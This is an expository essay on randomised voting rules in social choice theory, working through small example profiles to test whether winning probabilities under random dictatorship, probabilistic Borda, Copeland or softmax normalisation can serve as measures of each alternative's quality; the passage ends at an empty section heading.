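# Voting rules that give each alternative a winning probability, and whether that probability measures quality

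## From a single winner to a probability for each alternative

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision, such as electing a candidate, hiring someone or dividing a town's budget. Most voting rules in the field pick a single winner. A randomised voting rule instead gives each option a probability of winning, and the group can then draw the winner using those probabilities. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the probabilities to measure how good each option is, without holding a draw. This is attractive because a group that learns only who won cannot tell whether the runner-up came close. Whether it works depends on how the rule calculates the probabilities and on what "good" means.

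### Ballots, scores and lotteries

The m options on the ballot are called *alternatives*. Each of the n voters submits a *ranking*, which lists all the alternatives from best to worst, here without ties. Together, the rankings make up the *profile*.

A ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. Someone who slightly prefers a to b and someone who cannot stand b may submit identical ballots. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) models this loss explicitly. Each voter has a positive number, called a utility, for every alternative, and the ranking records only the order of these numbers.

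A deterministic voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several winners if they tie. Many such rules use *scores*. A positional scoring rule assigns points to each place in a ranking, adds up the points each alternative receives from all voters, and elects the alternative with the highest total. Plurality, the first-past-the-post rule, gives one point for first place and none for any other place. With m alternatives, the Borda score gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

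A *lottery* is a list of probabilities, one per alternative, that add up to 1. A randomised voting rule takes a profile and returns a lottery, and the *winning probability* of an alternative is its probability in that lottery. A lottery may give one alternative probability 1, so a deterministic rule that never ties is a special case. Some rules leave several lotteries tied, so Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, define a rule as returning a set of lotteries. They also require that copying the whole electorate any number of times leaves the result unchanged. Five voters and five million voters with the same mix of rankings therefore get the same lotteries, so an alternative's winning probability does not indicate how many voters support it.

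### Why chance enters at all

In an election with two voters and two alternatives, Ann prefers a to b and Ben prefers b to a. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of randomised voting, uses this case to show that no deterministic rule can name a single winner and still satisfy two elementary fairness conditions, anonymity and neutrality. Anonymity means that the result does not depend on which voter cast which ballot, and neutrality means that it does not depend on what the alternatives are called.

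Suppose that a rule elects a. If Ann and Ben exchange ballots, a still wins by anonymity. Swapping the names a and b on the original ballots produces the same profile, but then b must win by neutrality. The rule would have to elect both a and b on the same profile, so no such rule exists. The same argument applies if the rule elects b.

A lottery avoids this difficulty. The two conditions require a and b to have equal probabilities, and since these add up to 1, each must be one half.

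Ordinary voting rules use chance for the same reason. Plurality and Borda are deterministic unless there is a tie, which people usually break by drawing lots, as Brandt points out. Armstrong and Mattei break ties uniformly at random because the other common method, a fixed order of precedence among the alternatives, would violate neutrality.

This argument doesn't apply to every election. With three voters and two alternatives, simple majority satisfies both conditions and always produces one winner. Brandt credits Hervé Moulin with working out, in 1983, exactly which numbers of voters and alternatives allow such a deterministic rule. Equal treatment is a good reason to toss a coin in a deadlock, but many randomised rules also give a chance of winning to alternatives that have plainly lost, and that needs a different justification.

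### Five voters and a cycle

One small profile, which Brandt also uses, is enough to show most of what can happen. Five voters rank three alternatives.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

When the alternatives are compared two at a time, three voters prefer a to b (the first pair and the single voter), and two prefer b to a. Four voters prefer b to c, against one, and three prefer c to a, against two. The majority margins, meaning the voters on one side minus the voters on the other, are 1 for a over b, 3 for b over c, and 1 for c over a. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. There is no Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other one head to head, so whichever alternative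 the group elects, at least three of the five voters prefer a particular other one.

*Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (Zeckhauser, 1969) explores whether a lottery could succeed where every single alternative fails, by letting lotteries stand as candidates in majority votes. In its example, a club of 101 members must pick one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans each find the musical only slightly better than the other group's favorite. The musical still wins its pairwise votes against both, because the ballet fans help it beat football and the football fans help it beat ballet. But a fifty-fifty lottery between football and ballet defeats the musical by 100 votes to 1.

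The lottery's victory does not last. Suppose that the one lover of musicals prefers football to ballet. Then football for certain defeats the lottery by 51 to 50, the musical defeats football by 51 to 50, and the lottery defeats the musical again. Zeckhauser showed that this is no accident of the example. If some alternative is the first choice of a majority, no lottery can defeat it. If none is, and ties are set aside, some single alternative or other lottery defeats any given lottery. The musical would be safe only if the fans on both sides were averse enough to the risk of their worst outcome. (Maximal lotteries, a construction that goes back to 1965, avoid the problem by counting the *expected* number of voters on each side.)

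Zeckhauser's voters choose between lotteries, so they need opinions about gambles. Those opinions show how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another, which a ranking does not. For example, a football fan who accepts an even chance of ballet to avoid the musical shows how little they value the musical. Zeckhauser did not supply a rule that turns ordinary ballots into probabilities.

The simplest such rule is to draw one ballot at random and elect the alternative at the top of it. This is usually called random dictatorship, because one voter decides the outcome, though nobody knows beforehand which one. For the five voters, a and b each come first on two ballots and c on one, so a and b each win with probability 2/5 and c with probability 1/5. Plurality with a coin toss for ties would instead give a and b a probability of 1/2 each and c no chance.

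Brandt credits the first formal studies of voting by lottery to Zeckhauser, Fishburn (*Lotteries and social choices*, 1972) and Michael Intriligator (1973). In Intriligator's model, each voter submits probabilities instead of a ranking, and the group's probabilities are the plain average of the voters' own. Intriligator proved that averaging is the only method with three properties: it always yields a lottery, it gives zero to any alternative that every voter gives zero, and when one voter raises the probability for an alternative, the group's probability rises too, at a rate that is the same for every voter. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) adds a second stage, which picks an alternative at random using the averaged probabilities. If each of the five voters puts the whole probability on a first choice, the average is (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), the same as the probabilities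 from the hat.

### A draw, a division or a report

One way to use the lottery (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is to draw the winner from it. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot, and Brandt notes that people widely regarded this as a principal characteristic of democracy. Amar (1984) proposed electing legislators this way. Citizens would vote in local districts much as they do now, and an official would then draw one ballot at random and seat the candidate named on it, so a candidate with 60 percent of the vote would have a 60 percent chance of winning. Amar was concerned with justice for minorities under majority rule. A party with 40 percent support in each of a hundred two-party districts wins no seats under plurality but could expect about forty under lottery voting. In any single district, though, the draw can seat a candidate whom most people there voted against. In the five-voter example, c wins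 with probability 1/5, even though four of the five voters prefer b to c.

The group can also use the probabilities as shares of time or money. Aziz (2020), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, observes that a probability, an equal share of time and an equal frequency over many repeated decisions are mathematically the same. If a, b and c are genres of music on a shared radio station, the five voters can give two-fifths of the airtime to a, two-fifths to b and one-fifth to c. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending, the shares can be fractions of the budget. Aziz thinks the approach may be especially useful here, because many people dislike leaving an important decision to a coin toss.

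The group can also use the probabilities only as advice, without drawing a winner at random, as Zhao and colleagues intended. Their motivating example is a hiring decision in which the deciders cannot rank every candidate. A computer system therefore asks other employees questions, chosen to yield the most information for their cost, and uses the answers to estimate the deciders' preferences. It then applies a randomised voting rule to the estimated preferences and shows the deciders each candidate's winning probability.

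All of these uses involve the same arithmetic, but they should not all be judged by the same standard. A draw or a division can succeed by being fair, and it is easy to argue that a fifth of the voters should get a fifth of the chances or the airtime. That argument does not imply that their favourite is half as good as an alternative that gets two-fifths. A report succeeds only if its numbers are informative about the alternatives, which fairness between voters does not guarantee.

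### The quality reading

Zhao and colleagues wrote that winning probabilities "can be viewed as normalized scores over all alternatives". Normalising a score here means dividing it by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1. They also wrote that these probabilities provide "a quantitative measure of the quality of each alternative". In their example, a reader may take an alternative with a winning probability of 0.8 to be "much better" than the rest.

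The remark stands in their discussion of related work, as a reason to prefer a distribution over a bare recommendation. They did not define quality, and their experiments did not test the claim. In simulations with ten alternatives they measured how far the winning probabilities that the system estimated lay from the ones it would have computed had it known the voters' preferences exactly. That is a test of whether the system recovers the probabilities. Whether the probabilities track quality is a separate matter, and for them to do so, several things would have to be true:

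- The order must be right. A higher winning probability has to mean a better alternative, and equal probabilities equally good ones. On the first-choice lottery, a and b would be equally good and c worse than both. Yet three of the five voters prefer c to a. This does not refute the reading on its own, since with a majority cycle any strict order of the three contradicts some majority, but it does mean that "better" cannot simply mean "preferred by most voters".
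- Ratios must mean something. If 2/5 against 1/5 is to show that a is twice as good as c, quality needs a natural zero, as length has and temperature in Celsius does not. Probability zero would have to mark an alternative with no merit. Under random dictatorship an alternative that every voter ranks second gets zero, exactly like one that every voter ranks last. "Much better" is a looser phrase than "four times as good", but it too needs the size of a gap to carry information beyond the order.
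- Figures from different elections must be comparable, at least if 0.8 is to be a mark of excellence wherever it turns up. With one rival, 0.8 is four times the rival's probability. With nine rivals that share the remainder equally, it is thirty-six times the probability of each. And because the probabilities add up to 1, two superb alternatives that split the voters evenly get one half each, and so do two dreadful ones.

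A user could give up the last requirement and treat the numbers as relative to one ballot paper. If the user also gave up the ratios, only a ranking of the alternatives would remain, and a ranking doesn't require probabilities.

The scores also depend on the choice of rule. Zhao and colleagues built their system to accept any randomised voting rule based on scores, and they listed plurality, Borda and Copeland (which counts how many others an alternative beats head to head) as examples. On the five ballots above, plurality ties a and b ahead of c, Borda ranks b first, a second and c third, and Copeland ties all three. If quality is a single thing, at most one of these orders can be correct.

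## How scores are turned into probabilities

Plurality, Borda and Copeland give different results for the five ballots because they count different things. After a group chooses a way of counting, it still has to convert the scores into probabilities, and how it does so can change those probabilities as much as changing the rule would.

### Dividing by the total

The usual method is to divide each alternative's score by the sum of all the scores. If s(x) is the score of alternative x, a *proportional rule* gives x the winning probability

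p(x) = s(x) / (sum of the scores of all m alternatives).

Zhao and colleagues use this formula to define the randomised version of any voting rule that gives each alternative a score. The formula works only if no score is negative and at least one is above zero.

Under Borda, each of the five voters gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Two voters rank alternative a first, one ranks it second and two rank it last, so a scores 5. Alternative b scores 6 and c scores 4. Under Copeland, each alternative scores 1 because it beats exactly one other.

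| Rule | Scores of a, b, c | Sum | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship (first-choice votes) | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Probabilistic Borda | 5, 6, 4 | 15 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/15 |
| Randomised Copeland | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Brandt gives the Borda scores for this profile as 5, 6 and 3, and the lottery as 5/14, 6/14 and 3/14. This is an arithmetic error, because the scores add up to 14 but should add up to 15, with each of the five voters giving 3 points.

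Under positional rules such as Borda, and under Copeland, the sum in the denominator is the same for every profile of a given size. Each voter hands out m(m−1)/2 Borda points, and Copeland awards one point for each pair of alternatives, which also makes m(m−1)/2. As a result, an alternative's probability under a positional rule depends only on the places that voters give it. If a voter who ranks a first swaps b and c, a's probability stays the same. Approval voting, in which voters tick as many names as they like, has no fixed total, so a voter who ticks one more name reduces the winning probability of every other alternative that has any votes, although none of them has lost a vote.

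### Draws that need no totals

A group can draw a winner from these lotteries without adding up any scores. For a positional rule, an official draws a voter at random, with equal chances. The official then draws a place in that voter's ranking, with probabilities proportional to the points for each place, and elects the alternative the voter put there. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* that this two-stage draw gives each alternative the same winning probability as the formula.

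With three alternatives and Borda points, each voter gives two-thirds of their points to their first choice and one-third to their second. With probability 2/5, the official draws one of the two voters who rank *a* first, and then picks that voter's first choice with probability 2/3. With probability 1/5, the official draws the voter who ranks *a* second, and then picks that voter's second choice with probability 1/3. So *a* wins with probability 2/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/3, as in the table.

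This version needs very little information, since only one voter has to answer one question, such as "what is your second choice?" Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, quotes an older form proposed by Zeckhauser. Every voter gets q ballots for a first choice, r for a second and s for a third, where q > r > s, and one ballot is then drawn from all of them. Setting q, r and s to 2, 1 and 0 gives probabilistic Borda for three alternatives.

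Probabilistic Borda can also work with pairs. The official draws two alternatives at random, then one voter at random, and elects whichever of the two that voter prefers. This works because a Borda score counts pairwise preferences. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every rival ranked below it, so with m alternatives, first place earns m−1 points and second place m−2. An alternative's total is therefore the number of times a voter prefers it to a rival.

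In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) writes the rule as the sum of the shares of voters who prefer x to each of its rivals, divided by the number of pairs of alternatives. Two-fifths of the five voters prefer b to a and four-fifths prefer b to c, so b's shares add up to 6/5. Dividing by the three pairs gives b a winning probability of 2/5.

Randomised Copeland lets the majority, instead of one randomly drawn voter, decide between the two alternatives. Gibbard described it as collecting the ballots, drawing two names from a hat and holding a majority vote between them, and listed it among some "unattractive" examples. In the five-voter profile, the official draws each pair with probability 1/3. Alternative a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so each wins with probability 1/3. The four-to-one victory of b over c counts no more than either of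 the other two, which are three to two.

The two pairwise draws differ most clearly when there are only two alternatives, because the official then always draws the same pair. Randomised Copeland elects the majority's choice with certainty, unless there is a tie. Probabilistic Borda, like random dictatorship, gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the votes. If 51 percent of voters prefer x to y, x wins with probability 1 under randomised Copeland and 0.51 under probabilistic Borda.

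### Two families of rules

*Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (Barberà, 1979) generalises these constructions into two families. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) defines both families exactly.

A *point voting* rule assigns a fixed amount of probability to each place in a voter's ranking. The amounts cannot be negative, cannot increase from first place to last, and must add up to 1/n, because each of the n voters controls an equal share of the total probability. An alternative's winning probability is the sum of the amounts it receives from all voters. Every proportional rule for positional scores takes this form once its scores are divided by the total points awarded by all voters.

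To find the winning probability of an alternative x, a *supporting size* rule counts the voters who prefer x to each rival y, converts each count k into an amount of probability b(k), and adds these amounts. b(k) must never be negative or decrease as k increases, and b(k) + b(n−k) must equal 2/(m(m−1)). This sum is 1 divided by the number of pairs, so each pair has the same amount of probability to split between its two alternatives.

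With five voters and three alternatives, a probability of 1/3 is divided between the two alternatives in each pair. The table shows how much of that 1/3 an alternative receives, depending on how many voters prefer it to the other.

| Voters who prefer x to y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Borda | 0 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 |
| Randomised Copeland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
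| Coin toss unless four voters agree | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The rule in the last row satisfies all the conditions. It treats a three-to-two vote as a tie and splits the pair's probability evenly. On the five ballots, it gives probabilities of 1/3 to a, 1/2 to b and 1/6 to c. Randomised Copeland gives all three equal chances, although both rules use the same pairwise votes and give larger majorities at least as much weight as smaller ones.

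Probabilistic Borda is both a point voting rule and a supporting size rule. With three or more alternatives, random dictatorship is only a point voting rule, and randomised Copeland is only a supporting size rule. Barberà proved that the rules in these two families, together with their mixtures, are exactly the anonymous and neutral rules that are strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking.

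Barberà's work did not become widely known. According to Brandt and colleagues, several later authors rediscovered the randomised versions of Borda and Copeland, apparently unaware of it. The name "probabilistic Borda rule" comes from Heckelman's *Probabilistic Borda rule voting* (2003), which sets each alternative's chance of winning equal to its Borda score divided by the total possible Borda points. Heckelman argued for the rule on the grounds that voters cannot gain from insincere rankings and that a majority coalition cannot take every decision. Heckelman also listed two drawbacks. People have more reason to add alternatives to the ballot to shift the odds, and a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses to every other one head to head, can win.

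An example in Brandt's survey shows how the second drawback arises. Three voters rank a first, b second and c third, and two rank b first, c second and a third. Alternative c loses to a by three votes to two and to b by five votes to none. But it gets 2 of the 15 Borda points, from the two voters who prefer it to a, so it wins with probability 2/15. Random dictatorship and randomised Copeland both give it no chance. Under Borda, c wins when the official draws a and c and then draws one of the two voters who prefer c.

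### Moving the zero

Many people would describe Borda for three alternatives as giving 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, instead of 2, 1 and 0. Every alternative then gains 1 extra point from each voter, so the order stays the same and a deterministic rule picks the same winner. The probabilities under a proportional rule do change. In the five-voter profile, the scores become 10, 11 and 9 out of 30, and the lottery changes from (1/3, 2/5, 4/15) to (10/30, 11/30, 9/30).

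The new lottery is exactly halfway between the old one and equal chances for all. In general, suppose that a voter originally hands out S points in total and that a constant k is added to the points for each of the m places. The new winning probability is

(1−w) × p(x) + w × 1/m, where w = mk/(S + mk).

The new lottery is therefore equivalent to picking an alternative uniformly at random with probability w and using the old rule otherwise. With S = 3, m = 3 and k = 1, w is 1/2. With k = 10, w is 10/11, so the ballots are used with probability only 1/11.

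Armstrong and Mattei note that the points in a deterministic scoring rule can be shifted or rescaled without changing the result, while those in a randomised rule can only be rescaled. Multiplying all the points by ten multiplies every score and the total by ten, so the probabilities stay the same. One of their proofs also helps show what adding a constant does. They split any non-increasing list of points into components, each of which gives one point to a voter's top k alternatives, for some k, and none to the rest. The points (2, 1, 0) are the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The points (3, 2, 1) have the additional component (1, 1, 1), which rewards every alternative equally and so contains no information about the voter's preferences.

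Probabilistic Borda for three alternatives can be carried out by drawing a voter at random. With probability 1/3, the voter's first choice wins outright, and with probability 2/3, a coin toss decides between the voter's top two. With the points (3, 2, 1), the first choice wins outright with probability 1/6, a coin toss decides between the top two with probability 1/3, and all three alternatives have an equal chance with probability 1/2.

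Some rules include such a component on purpose. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule by Lee that, half of the time, ignores the votes and picks evenly among all m alternatives. Otherwise, it draws a voter and picks evenly among that voter's top ∛m alternatives. With 27 alternatives, each of a voter's top three places carries ten times as much probability as any lower place. An alternative that every voter ranks last still wins with probability 1/54. Lee designed the rule to limit the worst-case loss of welfare, and ignoring the votes half of the time serves that purpose, so 1/54 does not measure the last alternative's merit.

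The table shows what different zero points do to the same Borda information.

| Points or adjustment | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | p(b) divided by p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 1.50 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 1.22 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 1.04 |
| 2, 1, 0, then subtract the lowest total | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | undefined |

The last row subtracts c's score of 4 from all three totals, leaving 1, 2 and 0, so b looks twice as good as a. With the points 2, 1 and 0, b looks 20% better than a, and with 3, 2 and 1 it looks 10% better. In every row, the gap between b and a equals the gap between a and c. Shifting and rescaling the points preserves the order of the alternatives and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the ratios between the probabilities.

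The zero point of Borda scores depends on convention, even though last place gets no points. The majority margins show this. Brandt's formula for an alternative's Borda score, when there are three alternatives, is half the sum of its margins against its rivals, plus n. For the five voters, the halved sums are 0 for a, 1 for b and −1 for c. These have the same order and gaps as the Borda scores, but they can't be divided by their total because it is 0. This is true in every profile, since each margin in favour of one alternative is a margin against another. Adding n = 5 to each gives the scores 5, 6 and 4, which can be divided by their total.

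An alternative that everyone ranks last has a halved sum of −n, so n is the smallest constant that keeps every score nonnegative in every possible profile. A larger constant would mix in a random draw that ignores the ballots. The usual Borda points are therefore a sensible choice for a lottery. However, an alternative gets zero when every voter ranks it last, and voters may well rank an excellent alternative last if the others are even better.

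The *harmonic* rule, which Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study, has the same problem as Borda. It gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so no place gets 0. On the five ballots, its proportional lottery is roughly (0.345, 0.364, 0.291). Subtracting 1/3 from each place's score, so that last place gets 0, changes the lottery to (0.36, 0.40, 0.24), even though the two versions always agree as deterministic rules.

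### Exponential normalisation

Another formula avoids the choice of a zero point. It first raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score divided by a positive constant T, and then divides by the total:

p(x) = exp(s(x)/T) / (sum of exp(s(y)/T) over all alternatives y).

In machine learning this is usually called *softmax*, and T is called the *temperature*. Scores can be negative. Adding a constant to every score multiplies each term by the same factor, which cancels, so the margin sums 0, 1 and −1 give the same lottery as the Borda scores 5, 6 and 4.

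Rescaling the scores changes the probabilities under softmax, but not under a proportional rule. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving T. Under a proportional rule, the ratio between two alternatives' probabilities equals the ratio between their scores, whereas under softmax it depends on the difference between their scores. At T = 1, an alternative with one more point than another is about 2.718 times as likely to win, whether the scores are 6 and 5 or 1,006 and 1,005.

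Everything then turns on the temperature. These are the softmax probabilities for the Borda scores of the five-voter profile.

| Temperature T | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| 0.635 | 0.166 | 0.800 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |

At high temperatures the lottery approaches equal chances, and at low ones it approaches the deterministic Borda rule, which elects b. By choosing the temperature, a user can give b any probability between 1/3 and 1. Setting T = 0.635, for example, gives b a probability of 0.8, so that b counts as "much better" in the sense of Zhao and colleagues, but the ballots provide no reason to prefer this temperature to any other.

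Softmax probabilities can also change with the number of voters, even when the mix of opinions stays the same. If another voter with the same ranking joins each of the five voters, the Borda scores double to 10, 12 and 8. A proportional rule gives the same lottery as before, but softmax at T = 1 raises b's probability from 0.665 to 0.867. Dividing the scores by the number of voters before applying softmax solves this, but one must still choose a temperature for the averages.

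In some settings, data determine the scale. Zhao and colleagues use the same exponential formula to model how one voter picks a favourite, with the voter's utilities in place of the scores. They estimate these utilities from answers to questions, and people who choose more consistently have larger estimated gaps between utilities. Borda scores are not estimated this way, so nothing comparable fixes T.

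Armstrong and Mattei suggest, for future work, a "temperature" that would control how random a voting rule is. They hope to combine the higher welfare of deterministic rules with the fairness and truthfulness of randomised ones. Softmax applied to Borda scores would not provide the truthfulness, because it lies outside Barberà's two families and their mixtures, so it is not strategyproof.

### A ceiling of 2/m

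When winning probabilities are proportional to Borda or Copeland scores, no alternative can win with probability above 2/m, where m is the number of alternatives. With n voters, the highest possible Borda score is n(m−1), which an alternative gets when every voter ranks it first. All the Borda scores add up to n × m(m−1)/2, and dividing the highest score by this total gives 2/m. For Copeland, the highest score is m−1 and the total is m(m−1)/2, so the limit is the same.

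With pairwise draws, an alternative's winning probability is at most 2/m, because it can win only if the official draws its name as one of the two. Voters influence the outcome only after the draw. Brandt and colleagues prove the same limit for every supporting size rule, because an alternative has m−1 rivals and can get a winning probability of at most 2/(m(m−1)) from its comparison with each.

The highest possible winning probability is 1 with two alternatives, 2/3 with three, 1/2 with four and 2/5 with five. Neither rule can therefore give an alternative a winning probability of 0.8 when there are three or more. If ten candidates apply for a job and every voter ranks the same one first, that candidate's winning probability is only 0.2. If the voters also agree on the rest of the ranking, the candidate in second place gets 8/45, or about 0.178, even though no voter prefers that candidate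 to the favourite.

Under any point voting rule, an alternative's winning probability can be no higher than the share of a voter's points that goes to first place. This limit can be much higher or lower than 2/m, as the probabilities of a unanimous favourite among ten alternatives show.

| Rule | Winning probability of a unanimous favourite among ten |
|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1 |
| Harmonic points (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) | 0.34 |
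| Probabilistic Borda (9, 8, …, 0) | 0.20 |
| Randomised Copeland | 0.20 |
| Borda with 10, 9, …, 1 points | 0.18 |
| Veto (one point for every place but the last) | 0.11 |

A point voting rule can give an alternative a winning probability of 0.8 only if first place carries at least four-fifths of each voter's points. Of plurality, Borda and Copeland, only plurality can produce Zhao and colleagues' illustrative 0.8 in an election with more than two alternatives.

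Two rules with the same maximum probability may also reach it under different conditions. Probabilistic Borda gives 2/m only to an alternative that every voter ranks first, while randomised Copeland gives it to any Condorcet winner, however narrow the victories. With 101 voters and ten alternatives, an alternative that wins each head-to-head vote by 51 to 50 has a probability of 0.2 under randomised Copeland, the same as if every voter had ranked it first. Under probabilistic Borda its probability is about 0.101, barely above the 0.1 it would have if the winner were chosen uniformly at random.

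### Comparisons between rules and elections

Winning probabilities from different rules are not on a common scale. In the five-voter profile, b gets 2/5 from both random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda. Under random dictatorship, where the maximum is 1, this means two of the five voters rank b first. Under probabilistic Borda, where the maximum is 2/3, it means b wins 60 percent of its pairwise comparisons, counted voter by voter.

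The same caution applies to errors in estimated probabilities. Zhao and colleagues calculated these errors by adding up the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities and halving the sum. With ten alternatives, a system that learned nothing and gave each an equal chance could be wrong by as much as 0.9 under random dictatorship, but by no more than about 0.28 under probabilistic Borda, because all Borda lotteries are then fairly close to equal chances. An error of a given size is therefore a worse result for Borda than for random dictatorship.

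For a similar reason, winning probabilities are not comparable between elections with different numbers of alternatives. Under probabilistic Borda, a winning probability of 0.2 is the highest possible among ten alternatives but only average among five. If a hiring committee compared this year's leading candidate with last year's by winning probability, the difference would mostly reflect the lengths of the two shortlists.

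Under probabilistic Borda, multiplying an alternative's winning probability by m/2 corrects for the number of alternatives. The result is the share of voters who prefer the alternative to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. In the five-voter profile this is 0.5 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c. A unanimous favourite gets 1 however many alternatives there are, and an alternative that does no better or worse than its rivals on average gets 0.5. For randomised Copeland, the same multiplication gives the share of head-to-head contests that the alternative wins, with ties counting as half a win. The corrected figures add up to m/2 instead of 1, so a group still needs the original probabilities to draw a winner.

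## What the probabilities measure

Each proportional rule's winning probabilities summarise the ballots in a different way. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their formula with three voters, whose rankings from best to worst are abc, acb and bac. The table adds Copeland to the two rules they work out.

| Rule | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | What the probability reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | The share of voters who rank the alternative first |
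| Probabilistic Borda | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 2/m times the chance that a random voter prefers the alternative to a random rival |
| Randomised Copeland | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/m times the share of its majority contests that the alternative wins, with a tie as half a win |

Random dictatorship and randomised Copeland produce the same lottery here, but the probabilities measure different things. Alternative a gets 2/3 under random dictatorship because two of the three voters rank it first. Under randomised Copeland, it gets 2/3 because it beats both rivals, and this is the highest probability the rule can give when there are three alternatives. Alternative c gets zero under random dictatorship because nobody ranks it first, and under randomised Copeland because it loses both its contests. Under Borda, it gets 1/9 because one voter prefers it to b.

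Borda gives every rival the same weight, so an alternative's result depends on which rivals it faces. Nehring (2018) considers this a serious weakness and suggests weighting each rival by how often voters rank it first.

### Five meanings of quality

Two possible meanings of "quality" are facts about the ballots. One is *support*, the number of voters who back an alternative. If backing means ranking first, an alternative's winning probability under random dictatorship is exactly its share of support. Copeland measures another kind of support, the number of majority contests an alternative can win. The other meaning is *average rank*, where first place counts as 1. Under probabilistic Borda, one of m alternatives with average rank r wins with probability 2(m − r)/(m(m − 1)). In the three-voter example, a has an average rank of 4/3, which gives 5/9.

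The remaining meanings concern things the ballots don't directly record, so they need further assumptions. *Strength* is an alternative's tendency to come first in a statistical model of how voters produce rankings. *Welfare* is the total benefit voters would get from an alternative. *Correctness* applies when there is a right answer that doesn't depend on the votes, such as which of two bridge designs can carry more weight.

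The alternative with more support can produce less total welfare, even when there are only two alternatives. Suppose that 60 voters get a benefit of 0.6 from a and 0.5 from b, while 40 voters get nothing from a and 1 from b. Alternative a wins with probability 0.6 under random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda, and with certainty under randomised Copeland, but its total welfare is 36 and b's is 70. If the 60 voters strongly preferred a and the 40 only slightly preferred b, the ballots would be the same but a would have the higher total welfare. No rule that uses only rankings can therefore determine which alternative is better for the group.

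Even asking voters about gambles may not be enough, because, as Zeckhauser points out, the answers put each voter's preferences on that voter's own scale, which need not allow comparisons between one person's benefit and another's. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) shows that in a large population that satisfies certain statistical regularities, the Borda rule can often identify an alternative whose total welfare is the highest or close to it. This supports using Borda to choose a winner, but an alternative with twice the Borda probability isn't necessarily twice as beneficial, because the ratio still depends on how many points last place gets.

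### When all voters share the same strengths

The quality reading is literally true in one case, which uses the *Plackett–Luce model*, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each alternative has a positive strength, scaled here so that all the strengths add up to 1. A voter fills first place by picking an alternative at random, with probabilities equal to the strengths. The voter then fills each later place from the remaining alternatives, with probabilities proportional to their strengths.

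Suppose that a, b and c have strengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A voter ranks a first with probability 0.8. Since b and c are equally strong, each is then equally likely to come second, so the ranking a, b, c has probability 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4.

If every voter draws a ranking independently from this model, a's expected share of first choices is 0.8, which equals its strength. The expected shares of b and c also equal their strengths, so random dictatorship estimates the strengths without any conversion. In a single election, the estimates usually differ slightly from the strengths. The standard deviation of a's share is 0.08 with 25 voters and 0.008 with 2,500.

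The other two rules give different numbers. Under the model, a voter prefers a to b with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9, and prefers a to c with the same probability. Under probabilistic Borda, a's expected winning probability is the sum of these two probabilities divided by the number of pairs, three, which is 16/27, or about 0.593. In a large electorate, a majority will almost certainly prefer a to each rival, so a's winning probability under randomised Copeland tends to 2/3.

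| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random dictatorship, expected | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probabilistic Borda, expected | 0.593 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Randomised Copeland, expected in a large electorate | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

In the last row, b and c are evenly matched. Unless they tie, one gets 1/3 in any particular election and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/6.

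Borda gives alternative a about three times the probability of b, although a's strength is eight times as great. Someone who trusts the model can still recover the strengths from the expected Borda probabilities, because only one set of strengths produces a given set of probabilities. The strengths can't be recovered from Copeland probabilities. If the strengths were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a would still get 2/3 in a large enough electorate, because it would still win both majority contests.

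### Strength and benefit

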